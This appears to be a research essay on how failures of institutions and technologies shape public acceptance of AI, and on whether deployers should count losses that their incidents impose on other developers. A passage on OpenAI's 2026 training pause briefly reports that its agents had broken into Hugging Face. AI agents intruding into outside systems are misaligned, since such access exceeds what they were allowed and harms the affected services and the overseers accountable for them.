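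In its 2025 trust survey, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, asked respondents how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes, including lower costs, fair treatment and protection of personal data. According to the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), 35% were not confident of any of them.

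People who expected their government to regulate new technologies properly were confident about 0.75 more of the six outcomes, on average, than otherwise similar people. This was the largest difference for any view of government. People who were confident that their country would cut greenhouse gas emissions were confident about 0.39 more, although emissions have little to do with AI. The OECD suggests that people may be making a general judgement about whether their government can handle difficult, long-term problems, which is close to what the institutional account predicts.

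However, the question was about government use of AI, so someone who likes AI but distrusts officials would also give low answers. The question on regulation named AI as an example of a new technology, which makes it similar to what it was supposed to predict. Trust also cannot explain the differences by age. The share with no confidence in any outcome was 24% among people aged 18 to 29 and 41% among those aged 50 and over, yet older people trust their national government slightly more than younger people do.

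Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to support regulating it, but trust in government or technology companies did not predict that support. People who want regulation may still accept AI, and some may be happy to use it precisely because it is regulated. But the result suggests that people's views on regulating AI start from their beliefs about AI itself.

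### Between people and within one person

All of these surveys questioned each person once, so they show a between-person association, meaning that people with more trust like AI more. This can exist without the within-person association that spillover from a failure requires, in which a person's opinion of AI changes when their trust changes.

In the invented example below, three people rate their trust in government and their liking for AI from 0 to 10. A scandal then lowers everyone's trust by two points.

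| Person | Trust before | Liking for AI before | Trust after | Liking after, if only between-person | Liking after, if also within-person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Ben | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Carla | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Before the scandal, trust and liking for AI are perfectly correlated, and in a single survey each extra point of trust would go with half a point of liking. If the association is only between people, opinion of AI doesn't change after the scandal. Ana, for example, may be a trusting, optimistic person who tends to think well of both governments and machines. If there is also a within-person association, everyone likes AI one point less afterwards. A survey taken only before the scandal can't be used to distinguish these two cases.

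Researchers who question the same people several times can estimate both associations at once:

liking for AI now = constant + B × (person's average trust) + W × (trust now − person's average trust) + error

B is the between-person association, and W is the within-person association. In the table, B is 0.5 in both cases, while W is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Anything about a person that stays the same, such as an optimistic temperament, affects B but does not affect W.

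*Political Trust and Attitudes Toward AI* (Koivula, Oksanen and colleagues, 2026) applied a model of this kind to a three-wave survey of 8,806 people in six European countries. People with more political trust, especially trust in the European Union, held more positive and fewer negative views of AI, and this between-person link was strong. This type of model also estimates a within-person link, but the conference abstract doesn't report one, possibly because it was weak or because the abstract was too short to include it. No other study seems to have published a within-person estimate.

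A weak link between changes in a person's political trust and changes in their opinion of AI would not be surprising, because political trust changes slowly. *Stability and change in political trust* used six panel studies, which interviewed the same people repeatedly, in five countries and found that trust was mostly stable over the medium to long term. If most people's trust hardly changes between interviews, a researcher would need a very large sample, or an event that changed trust sharply, to see whether opinion of AI changes with it.

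Even a clear within-person association would not show whether trust in institutions or opinion of AI changed first, and there is evidence that opinion of AI can affect trust in institutions. In experiments in the UK and the US, people read about a future in which AI either replaced human labour or created new jobs. Those who read that it would replace workers then reported significantly less trust in democratic institutions, according to AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy*. Liking AI may also raise trust in the companies that make it. In *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries*, Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues (2026) found that, among 11,259 users of AI, those with positive attitudes to AI trusted large technology companies more. The survey can't establish direction either, and its result is equally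 consistent with trust in the companies improving attitudes to AI.

### Stewardship and substitution

If institutional trust affects opinion of AI, a scandal that damages that trust should lower acceptance where people trust institutions to govern AI (stewardship). It should raise acceptance where AI appeals to people as a replacement for institutions they distrust (substitution).

Distrust can lead the same person to favor AI in one case and oppose it in another. Someone who thinks the staff of a benefits office are biased might prefer a computer to decide their claim but object to an AI system that those staff chose and control. Flanders and Nungsari propose that the direction of this effect depends on whether AI assists an authority or replaces a distrusted decision-maker. They suggest describing the same AI system to everyone in an experiment while varying who runs it, who owns it, who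 benefits and how much humans oversee it.

Most of the evidence from individuals fits stewardship better. Trust in government correlated with trust in AI in Japan and the UK, and confidence in regulation correlated with confidence in government AI across the OECD. A survey in China goes beyond these correlations by asking respondents to judge two AI systems with different relationships to their government.

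Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in China between February and April 2025 about DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, and the American ChatGPT. All had recently used both a Chinese and a foreign AI product. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted each chatbot's competence and how much they trusted it emotionally, such as whether they would share their feelings with it. They also rated their trust in the government's handling of AI, and the table compares people one standard deviation below and above the average on that rating.

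| Rating | Low institutional trust | High institutional trust | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust in DeepSeek | 3.20 | 3.68 | 0.48 |
| Emotional trust in ChatGPT | 3.11 | 3.25 | 0.14 |
| Trust in DeepSeek's competence | 3.36 | 3.81 | 0.45 |
| Trust in ChatGPT's competence | 3.38 | 3.62 | 0.24 |

DeepSeek and ChatGPT scored about the same among people with low trust in institutions. DeepSeek's advantage appeared mainly among people who trusted the government. Stewardship predicts this pattern because the Chinese government regulates DeepSeek and restricts access to ChatGPT.

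People who trusted the Chinese government also trusted ChatGPT somewhat more, which the government's stewardship of AI doesn't explain. They may be more trusting in general, or more inclined to give high ratings. Subtracting the difference in trust for ChatGPT from the difference for DeepSeek leaves 0.34 points of emotional trust and 0.21 points of trust in competence that seem specific to the Chinese system. So about a third of the apparent effect of institutional trust on emotional trust, and half of its effect on trust in competence, may have nothing to do with institutions governing the AI.

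The sample is narrow, since many respondents were students and all could get around the restrictions on foreign chatbots. The questions about institutional trust concerned AI policy, so they provide little evidence of whether a scandal in another area, such as food safety, would make people trust DeepSeek less. The survey took place only once, so pride in DeepSeek may have raised trust in the government's AI policy, rather than the other way around.

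There is also evidence for substitution at the individual level, but it is thinner. Flanders and Nungsari cite research by Molina and Sundar on online content moderation, where distrust of humans could go with greater trust in AI. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports a survey of about 4,000 people over several rounds in 2025, in which participants consistently said that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. That resembles the contrast effect, but it compares two averages. Substitution would require the people who trust their representatives least to trust AI most. A low opinion of politicians and a moderate opinion of chatbots would produce the same survey result even if the two were unrelated.

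### Evidence from country averages

The most striking evidence for substitution comes from comparing countries. Much of it relies on *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 47 countries that the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. The survey found that almost half of people worldwide were willing to trust AI. According to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*, 66% of respondents used AI regularly and 83% expected a wide range of benefits, but 70% thought regulation was necessary. Trust and acceptance were higher in many emerging economies than in rich ones.

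*On the relationship between interpersonal trust and trust in artificial intelligence* (2026) matched the Melbourne survey with the World Values Survey in 38 countries. Countries where people trusted each other less tended to trust AI more, with a correlation of −0.35. The paper's interpretation is that AI substitutes for people and institutions that seem untrustworthy. With only 38 countries, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.60 to −0.03, so the true correlation could be strong or close to zero.

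Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, compared the Melbourne results with the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index, which scores countries from 0 to 10. Countries that scored five points higher on the index had acceptance scores about 0.67 points lower. The gap shrank to about 0.23 points after they controlled for age, education, income and knowledge of AI. The pattern remained when they left out China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and when they used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom.

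Kiss and Rosa-García offer explanations other than substitution for lower acceptance of AI in democracies, including that people used to opaque decisions by the state demand less explanation from a machine, and that people who defer to authority accept what it introduces. Trust in government may also be higher in less democratic countries. According to their summary, *Key Factors Affecting European Reactions to AI* (2023) found that people in European countries the index rates as flawed democracies trusted government bodies more, and had a more positive attitude to AI, than people in full democracies. If so, people in less democratic countries may accept AI because they trust their government, which would be stewardship.

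The two country comparisons also take their measure of trust in AI from the same source, the Melbourne survey, so any flaw in that measure affects both. Kiss and Rosa-García warn, for instance, that online panels may recruit different kinds of people in different countries. If a panel in a poorer country consists mainly of educated city dwellers, it may overstate how much the whole population trusts AI.

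### Why country averages cannot show what individuals do

Even with perfect samples, a pattern across countries is weak evidence about the people in them. Pickering and colleagues found that in both Japan and the UK, individuals who trusted other people more also trusted AI more. Yet the average Japanese respondent trusted other people less than the average British respondent did (3.12 against 3.52) and trusted AI more (3.41 against 2.48), so the country averages alone would suggest the opposite relationship.

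Their figures also show how little the national difference owes to trust. Multiplying the gaps between the two countries in trust in people, government and scientists by the Japanese estimates in the earlier table gives

(3.12 − 3.52) × 0.11 + (3.36 − 2.85) × 0.15 + (4.19 − 4.76) × 0.29 ≈ −0.13

On this basis, Japanese respondents should trust AI about 0.13 points less than British respondents, but they trust it 0.93 points more, so other differences between the two countries outweigh the effect of trust in institutions. Japanese respondents were more optimistic about AI, and Pickering and colleagues suggest that labour shortages make automation look like a necessity in Japan. Some of the gap may come from how people use rating scales, since Japanese answers were less spread out than British ones on every 1-to-7 scale.

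The OECD found the same mismatch on a larger scale: people with high trust in government tended to be more positive about government AI, but countries with high trust did not. Flanders and Nungsari found a similar reversal. Their most favourable group, secular people who put personal choice first, had relatively little confidence in institutions, so they seem to favour AI as a substitute for institutions. Within that group, though, people with more confidence in institutions were more likely to favour AI.

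Country averages also make explanations look more powerful than they are for individuals. In Kiss and Rosa-García, the democracy index alone accounted for 49% of the variation in acceptance between 47 countries, while in Flanders and Nungsari, 11 groups accounted for 0.7% of the variation between individuals. Averaging removes the differences between people within a country, so a few national features can account for most of the remaining variation.

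Correlations between countries are therefore compatible with stewardship in every country, though this doesn't prove that substitution is rare. Anyone predicting how a scandal will affect opinion of AI within a country should use evidence about individuals.

### What a single failure could change

The surveys allow a rough estimate of how large spillover through lost trust could be. Suppose that a failure that didn't involve AI lowered every British adult's trust in the government by one point on the seven-point scale, and that the link of 0.16 across people between trust in the government and trust in AI were entirely causal. Trust in AI would then fall by 0.16 points (d = 0.12). This effect is small, but two surveys of about 1,050 people each, one before the failure and one after, would have an 80% chance of detecting it.

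A fall of that size across a whole population would be extraordinary. If only one person in five lost a point of trust, average trust in AI would fall by about 0.03 points, and each survey would need about 26,000 people to detect it. This may partly explain why hopes for AI in Britain did not visibly fall after Horizon or the theft of patient data.

The effect could be larger if the failure discredited the bodies that regulate technology. Suppose an inquiry found that a regulator had ignored years of warnings, and the share of people who expected proper regulation of new technology fell from 42%, the OECD average, to 32%. If the OECD's estimate reflects cause and effect, the average number of outcomes people expected from government AI would fall by 0.1 × 0.75, or 0.075 out of six. That is still small, but the people who changed their minds would each expect about 0.75 fewer outcomes, and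 they might be the most likely to object to a new system.

Failures in other technologies might also change opinion of AI by lowering optimism about science, which predicts that opinion better than trust does. If a reactor accident lowered optimism about science by a tenth of a standard deviation, the share of people who favoured AI would fall by about 0.5 to 1.7 percentage points, depending on the group. Nobody has shown that an accident would have this effect on optimism, and the surveys can't show it because they measured optimism only once.

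These estimates are probably too high, because part of the link between trust and opinion of AI across people may reflect general temperament. But they could be too low, because a single question measures trust imperfectly, which weakens the measured link. They also leave out any effect that doesn't depend on institutional trust, such as people grouping AI with the technology that failed.

In 2018 Zhang and Dafoe surveyed Americans shortly after the news that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data. The review *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* reports that Facebook was the organisation people trusted least to develop and manage AI, and that the scandal had probably lowered trust in technology companies. But people's trust in the organisations did not predict whether they supported developing AI, so a company could lose the public's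 trust without much effect on general support for the technology. There was no matching survey from before the scandal, so the size of any fall in trust is unknown.

A panel like the one Koivula and colleagues used could provide a much better test. If a large failure occurred in one of the six countries between two survey waves, researchers could check whether the people there who lost the most trust also became warier of AI. They could use the other five countries to estimate how opinion would have changed without the failure.

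## Judging a decision to deploy

A company about to launch an AI system can't wait for a panel study to show how far the effects of a failure would spread, but it can roughly estimate how much harm a loss of public acceptance would do and to whom. Much of that harm may fall on other developers and their users, so the company has little reason to consider it.

### Costs that fall on others

Suppose a launch brings a benefit worth $10 million and carries a 5% chance of a serious incident. An incident would do $40 million of direct harm, which the deployer would have to pay for. It would also make people less willing to use AI for a year, costing the deployer $60 million and other developers $150 million.

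deployer's expected gain = 10 − 0.05 × (40 + 60) = 5

society's expected gain = 10 − 0.05 × (40 + 60 + 150) = −2.5

With these costs, the launch benefits the deployer if the chance of an incident is below 10%, but it benefits society only if the chance is below 4%. If the chance is between 4% and 10%, a deployer that considers only its own interests will go ahead, although the launch makes society worse off.

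How long people stay wary matters a great deal. If the loss of acceptance lasted a month instead of a year, the combined loss of 210 would shrink to 17.5:

society's expected gain = 10 − 0.05 × (40 + 17.5) ≈ 7.1

Society breaks even if the loss lasts about nine months. Acceptance of self-driving cars recovered within about a month of the Tempe crash, and a loss that short would make this launch worthwhile, but concern about nuclear power lasted far longer after Three Mile Island. Society also breaks even if the loss lasts the full year but spreads less, so that other developers lose 100 instead of 150. Halving the direct harm would improve society's result by only 1.

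A bank replacing ordinary payment software could do the same calculation and include AI developers among the others. Since hopes for AI in Britain barely changed after the Horizon scandal, the bank would probably enter a small figure for the developers, though nobody has measured this effect well.

A company's loss is not always a loss to society. If a nervous customer leaves the deployer for a rival, the rival gains the business and the customer may be just as well served. The 60 and the 150 should therefore include only the value of useful things that people stop doing altogether.

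A successful launch may also help other developers by increasing public acceptance. In the example, launches succeed 95% of the time, and society would break even if each success were worth 2.6 to other developers. Slovic's asymmetry principle implies that bad news damages trust more than good news builds it, but to break even, a success would need less than a fiftieth of the effect of a failure. Support for self-driving cars rose in San Francisco while Waymo operated there, which suggests that such gains are possible.

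### What one firm's accident costs its rivals

The best estimates of losses to other firms come from older industries. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, followed the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations between 1980 and 2000. For 92 accidents that injured or killed someone, they compared firms' share prices over the following five days with the prices expected from the movement of the whole market. An average accident, with three or four injuries, cost the responsible firm about 1.4% of its value. Other firms in the same branch of the industry lost about 0.15%, and a further 0.83% if an employee died.

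These losses grew after the gas leak at Bhopal in 1984. An average accident cost other firms in the same branch about 0.3% before Bhopal and about 1.1% in the five years afterwards. Barnett and King left Bhopal itself out of the analysis, so these figures show how investors reacted to much smaller accidents. At the higher rate, two rivals of the same size as the responsible firm would together lose more than its 1.4%. The example's assumption that others lose more than the deployer is therefore plausible.

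The evidence for the increase is weaker than the evidence that losses spread. Only about 4% of the observations predate Bhopal, or about four accidents if each accident contributed the same number. Share prices also reflect expected profits, which can fall even if the public doesn't react. After Bhopal, one insurance broker complained that insurers had become reluctant to cover any business associated with chemicals, even when it posed no danger to the public.

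Consumers can abandon innocent firms too. In 2008, six babies died and more than 296,000 children fell ill in China after drinking infant formula contaminated with the chemical melamine. The government held 22 domestic manufacturers responsible and cleared the other 87. *Managing an Industrial Stigma Spillover* (Zhang, 2021) reports that customers largely stopped buying from all of them and turned to foreign brands, whose sales grew. Cleared manufacturers that did little more than point out that they were not on the list of guilty firms performed worse afterwards.

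Parents who switched to foreign brands may have been acting reasonably. About a fifth of domestic manufacturers had sold contaminated formula, and the authorities vouching for the rest had failed to prevent it. Foreign firms' gains offset some of the domestic firms' losses, so counting only the losses would overstate the cost to society.

### How industries have policed themselves

Firms that suffer from one another's accidents have a reason to check on one another. After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects each plant using teams that include experienced staff from other companies' plants. Barnett and King quote its founding chairman as saying, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". Inspectors from other companies understand the work and want to find faults before they cause an accident. But they also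 have a reason to keep faults quiet, because bad publicity for one plant could hurt their own.

Inspection did not quickly revive the nuclear industry. In 2008 Barnett and King noted that American regulators had approved no new nuclear plants since the accident, although high building costs had also discouraged buyers.

According to Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, the chemical industry's trade association started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 in response to the industry's poor public image, and firms hoped it would improve their reputation. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions of dollars on advertising. After the programme began, the effect of an average accident on other firms' share prices became negligible.

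However, King and Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that members did not reduce their pollution faster than non-members. Barnett and King therefore think the programme worked through outreach and communication, though they measured neither. Members may also have become safer in ways that pollution figures don't show, which would matter because accidents, not routine pollution, hurt other firms.

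An accident at a Responsible Care member did less damage to other companies, but members were no better protected than non-members from other firms' accidents. A firm that joined was therefore mostly protecting its rivals, which gives each firm a reason to stay out and benefit from others' membership. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* recommends impartial checks on compliance, often by third parties. Responsible Care had no such checks at first, and its leaders began disciplining some lax members only after researchers had published unflattering results.

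### Whether AI companies count losses to others

Bhardwaj argues in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that AI companies could learn a lot from the nuclear industry. These companies have begun to borrow the safety case from such industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In the example, a safety case would cover the direct harm of 40, but it would cover the 150 only if its writers took "acceptably" to include other developers' losses.

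In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for its own safety cases in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, calling them an "aspirational north star". *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, lists the main requirements. A safety case must explain how the company trains a model to behave as intended, confines it and monitors it. Someone else then writes a dissenting report, and each senior reviewer can veto the training run. After a serious incident, OpenAI must notify affected third parties quickly and publish its findings. None of these steps requires OpenAI to estimate how much an incident would harm other developers.

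OpenAI's other policies don't fill the gap. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that the law defines as "catastrophic" or "systemic", and customers leaving a rival would not easily fit either category. The 2025 *Preparedness Framework* includes "build trust" among its aims, but this means confidence that OpenAI is meeting its own commitments.

OpenAI also slowed its work in 2026. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it did this mainly because its agents had broken into Hugging Face and because early evidence suggested that an upcoming model might have critical hacking abilities. It mentioned "great cost and delays" to its own research but did not mention losses to other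 developers.

A pause can protect others even if the company does not intend it to, so companies that consider only their own losses will pause too rarely. Suppose that, in the example, a pause costs 3 and reduces the chance of an incident from 5% to 3%. The deployer would skip it because it would save the deployer only 0.02 × 100 = 2, even though it would save society 0.02 × 250 = 5. OpenAI did pause, perhaps because another incident so soon after the first would have been unusually damaging to it, or because it cared about more than its own losses.

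When one company pauses, its rivals don't necessarily follow. Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The leading companies did sign a joint letter on "pacing" AI development. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* goes further and calls for collective action by AI companies, together with government measures that "shift incentives". That would address the problem in the example, where the deployer's incentives differ from society's.

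Self-regulation is also under discussion. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for AI similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerages regulate themselves (Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning one (Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Later that month, six companies signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the commitment as keeping the US on a path of self-regulation. The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire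 auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

An inspector from another nuclear plant suffers if the inspected plant fails, while a hired auditor may lose a client by being too strict. In November, OpenAI began letting four outside organisations assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, with rules on conflicts of interest and publication (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*), but OpenAI chose the assessors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they select.

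Independent assessors may not reassure the public either. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement with many members who worry about AI. If people distrust the assessors, a favorable report from them may do little to increase acceptance.

### Attributing a fall in acceptance

No matter who should bear a loss of acceptance, someone first has to work out how much of it the deployer caused. Suppose acceptance of a new AI service falls by 6 points after its launch, and the service makes a widely reported error in that time. If acceptance of a comparison technology, such as an online service with no AI, falls by 4 points over the same period, the simple estimate is that the error reduced acceptance of the AI service by 2 points.

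That estimate is too low if the AI error also made people warier of the other online service. In the table below, the measured falls are always 6 and 4 points, but the real effect depends on what caused the 4-point fall.

| Why the comparison technology fell by 4 points | Effect of the error on the AI service | Effect of the error on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Other events lowered acceptance of both by 4 | Fall of 2 | None |
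| Other events lowered both by 1, and the error did the rest | Fall of 5 | Fall of 3 |
| The error caused the whole fall | Fall of 6 | Fall of 4 |
| Other events lowered both by 5, and the error made the comparison look better by 1 | Fall of 1 | Rise of 1 |

In the second row, subtracting the comparison leaves more than half of the damage to the AI service out of the estimate. It also treats the 3-point loss to the other service as background, although the deployer should have counted that loss as harm to others. A deployer that wants a small estimate could get one by choosing a comparison that its own failures are likely to damage.

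Failures elsewhere can cause the opposite mistake. If some people wrongly blame AI for a bank outage in the same month, acceptance of the AI service may fall more than acceptance of the comparison. The deployer would then get the blame for an outage it had nothing to do with.

### A measurement plan

A deployer can avoid most of these problems by planning the surveys before the launch.

| When | What to do | What it shows |
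|---|---|---|
| Six months and one month before launch | Ask about the service, a rival's version, AI in another field, an online service without AI, and bicycles | Whether opinion was already changing |
| At launch | Choose by lottery which areas get the service first | The effect of living with the service |
| Within a week of an incident | Repeat the questions, and ask what people think went wrong | The size and reach of the first reaction |
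| One, three and twelve months later | Repeat them again | How long the loss lasts |

The lottery can't show the effect of national headlines, because people in every area will see them. The surveys therefore also cover bicycles, to track general mood, and the service without AI, to show whether the damage spread beyond AI. They should also record how many people use each service and how many benefits claims or appointments they abandon. Longoni and colleagues point out that people usually can't choose whether a person or an algorithm handles their benefits claim, but they can choose not to apply.

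Detecting a 2-point effect takes a large sample. Suppose each person answers about both technologies, about half accept each one, and the correlation between the two answers is 0.5. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, each survey needs roughly

people per survey = 0.5 × (2.8 / 0.02)² = 9,800

The 2.8 comes from combining the usual 5% significance threshold with the 80% chance of success. For a 5-point effect, about 1,570 people per survey would be enough. Interviewing the same people each time would reduce the number of people needed, by an amount that depends on how steady their answers are.

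Few hospitals could afford surveys of 9,800 people, but an industry body could run one set of surveys for all its members. It should publish the questions and comparison technologies before any launch, so nobody can choose a flattering comparison afterwards. It should also have someone outside the industry analyse the answers.

### Whether mistaken reactions should count

Suppose the surveys show that one company's incident caused other developers a loss of 150, but engineers are confident that the other developers' systems are safe. There are two main views on whether a regulator should count that loss.

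On one view, the regulator should count the losses that public fear causes, even if the fear is mistaken. A patient who refuses a reliable AI reading and gets a diagnosis three months late is worse off whatever the reason for refusing. Kasperson and colleagues argue that traditional cost-benefit analysis underestimates the harm from some events because it leaves out such consequences. They also see public reactions as a corrective to experts' narrow definition of risk. Slovic's research showed that, besides the likely number of deaths, most people consider whether they chose the risk, whether they can control it and whether it could cause a catastrophe. A regulator may therefore learn something from their reaction that the engineers' figures leave out.

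The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts that fear is a real harm, but argues that policy should follow the actual size of risks, because people often fixate on a vivid outcome and ignore how unlikely it is. On this view, governments should usually answer exaggerated fear with information. If regulators treat fear as a reason to stop a technology, anyone who would benefit from stopping it has a reason to spread fear.

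Kasperson and colleagues' own paper includes two examples that support Sunstein's caution. After Three Mile Island, nuclear plants around the world shut down and restarted more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are by far the riskiest stages of operation. In 1984, when Americans were worried about chemicals in food and water, the US Environmental Protection Agency focused on exposure to a toxic fumigant from those sources and gave less attention to emissions from leaded petrol, which it knew were another significant source.

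Sunstein's approach depends on someone knowing the actual risk. For a technology with a long accident record, experts usually have a good estimate, and a public reaction far out of proportion to it is probably mistaken. A new AI system has little or no record, and experts have been badly wrong before, as the American nuclear regulator was in its 1975 safety study. Public reactions therefore deserve more weight as evidence when a technology is new.

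Counting a mistaken reaction doesn't have to mean cancelling the launch. Suppose that after an incident the deployer could spend 20 on an open investigation that shortened the loss of acceptance from a year to three months, cutting the loss from 210 to 52.5. Society's expected gain would be

10 − 0.05 × (40 + 20 + 52.5) ≈ 4.4

The launch would then be worthwhile. Both sides could support this, since the calculation includes the public's reaction and the remedy is better information.

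### Warranted trust

An investigation might also find that people were right to be worried. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that we should aim to place trust in the trustworthy, not to increase trust in general. A fall in acceptance that matches what an incident reveals is useful because it keeps people away from systems that are more dangerous than they had thought.

In the shared-part model, one example had people lowering their opinion of a second technology by 1.5 when the evidence justified only 0.5. One-third of that fall was warranted and two-thirds was excessive. Suppose the same were true of the 150 that other developers lose. A regulator who treated only excessive falls as a cost would leave out the warranted 50 and count the other 100. With the other figures unchanged, the launch would exactly break even:

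society's expected gain = 10 − 0.05 × (40 + 60 + 100) = 0

If a calculation counts every loss of acceptance as a cost, it can reward companies for managing opinion instead of safety. Suppose advertising could shorten the loss of acceptance from a year to a month, while safety work could reduce the chance of an incident from 5% to 3%. The deployer could then compare their value:

value of advertising to the deployer = 0.05 × (60 − 5) = 2.75

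value of safety work to the deployer = 0.02 × (40 + 60) = 2

The deployer would pay more for the advertising than for the safety work, although the advertising would prevent no incidents. Including other developers' losses makes this problem worse, because the advertising would then seem worth about 9.6 to society and the safety work only 5. If the system is dangerous, advertising that brings people back to it will also cause more injuries, which the calculation leaves out.

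Responsible Care shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether greater trust is warranted. A city manager who had toured an Exxon chemical plant said the tour had eased fears of the plant, and valued the company's openness. Visitors may have learned that the plants were safer than they had believed, or they may just have liked their hosts. Investors' calmer reactions to accidents fit either explanation.

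In Longoni and colleagues' experiments, putting a person in charge of an AI system's final decisions stopped people from holding one algorithm's failure against another. But this greater acceptance is warranted only if the person has the time to catch errors and the authority to correct them. A hospital could check by adding known mistakes to a sample of AI scan readings and counting how many the supervising doctors notice. If the doctors miss most of the mistakes, the hospital should not use their supervision to reassure patients.
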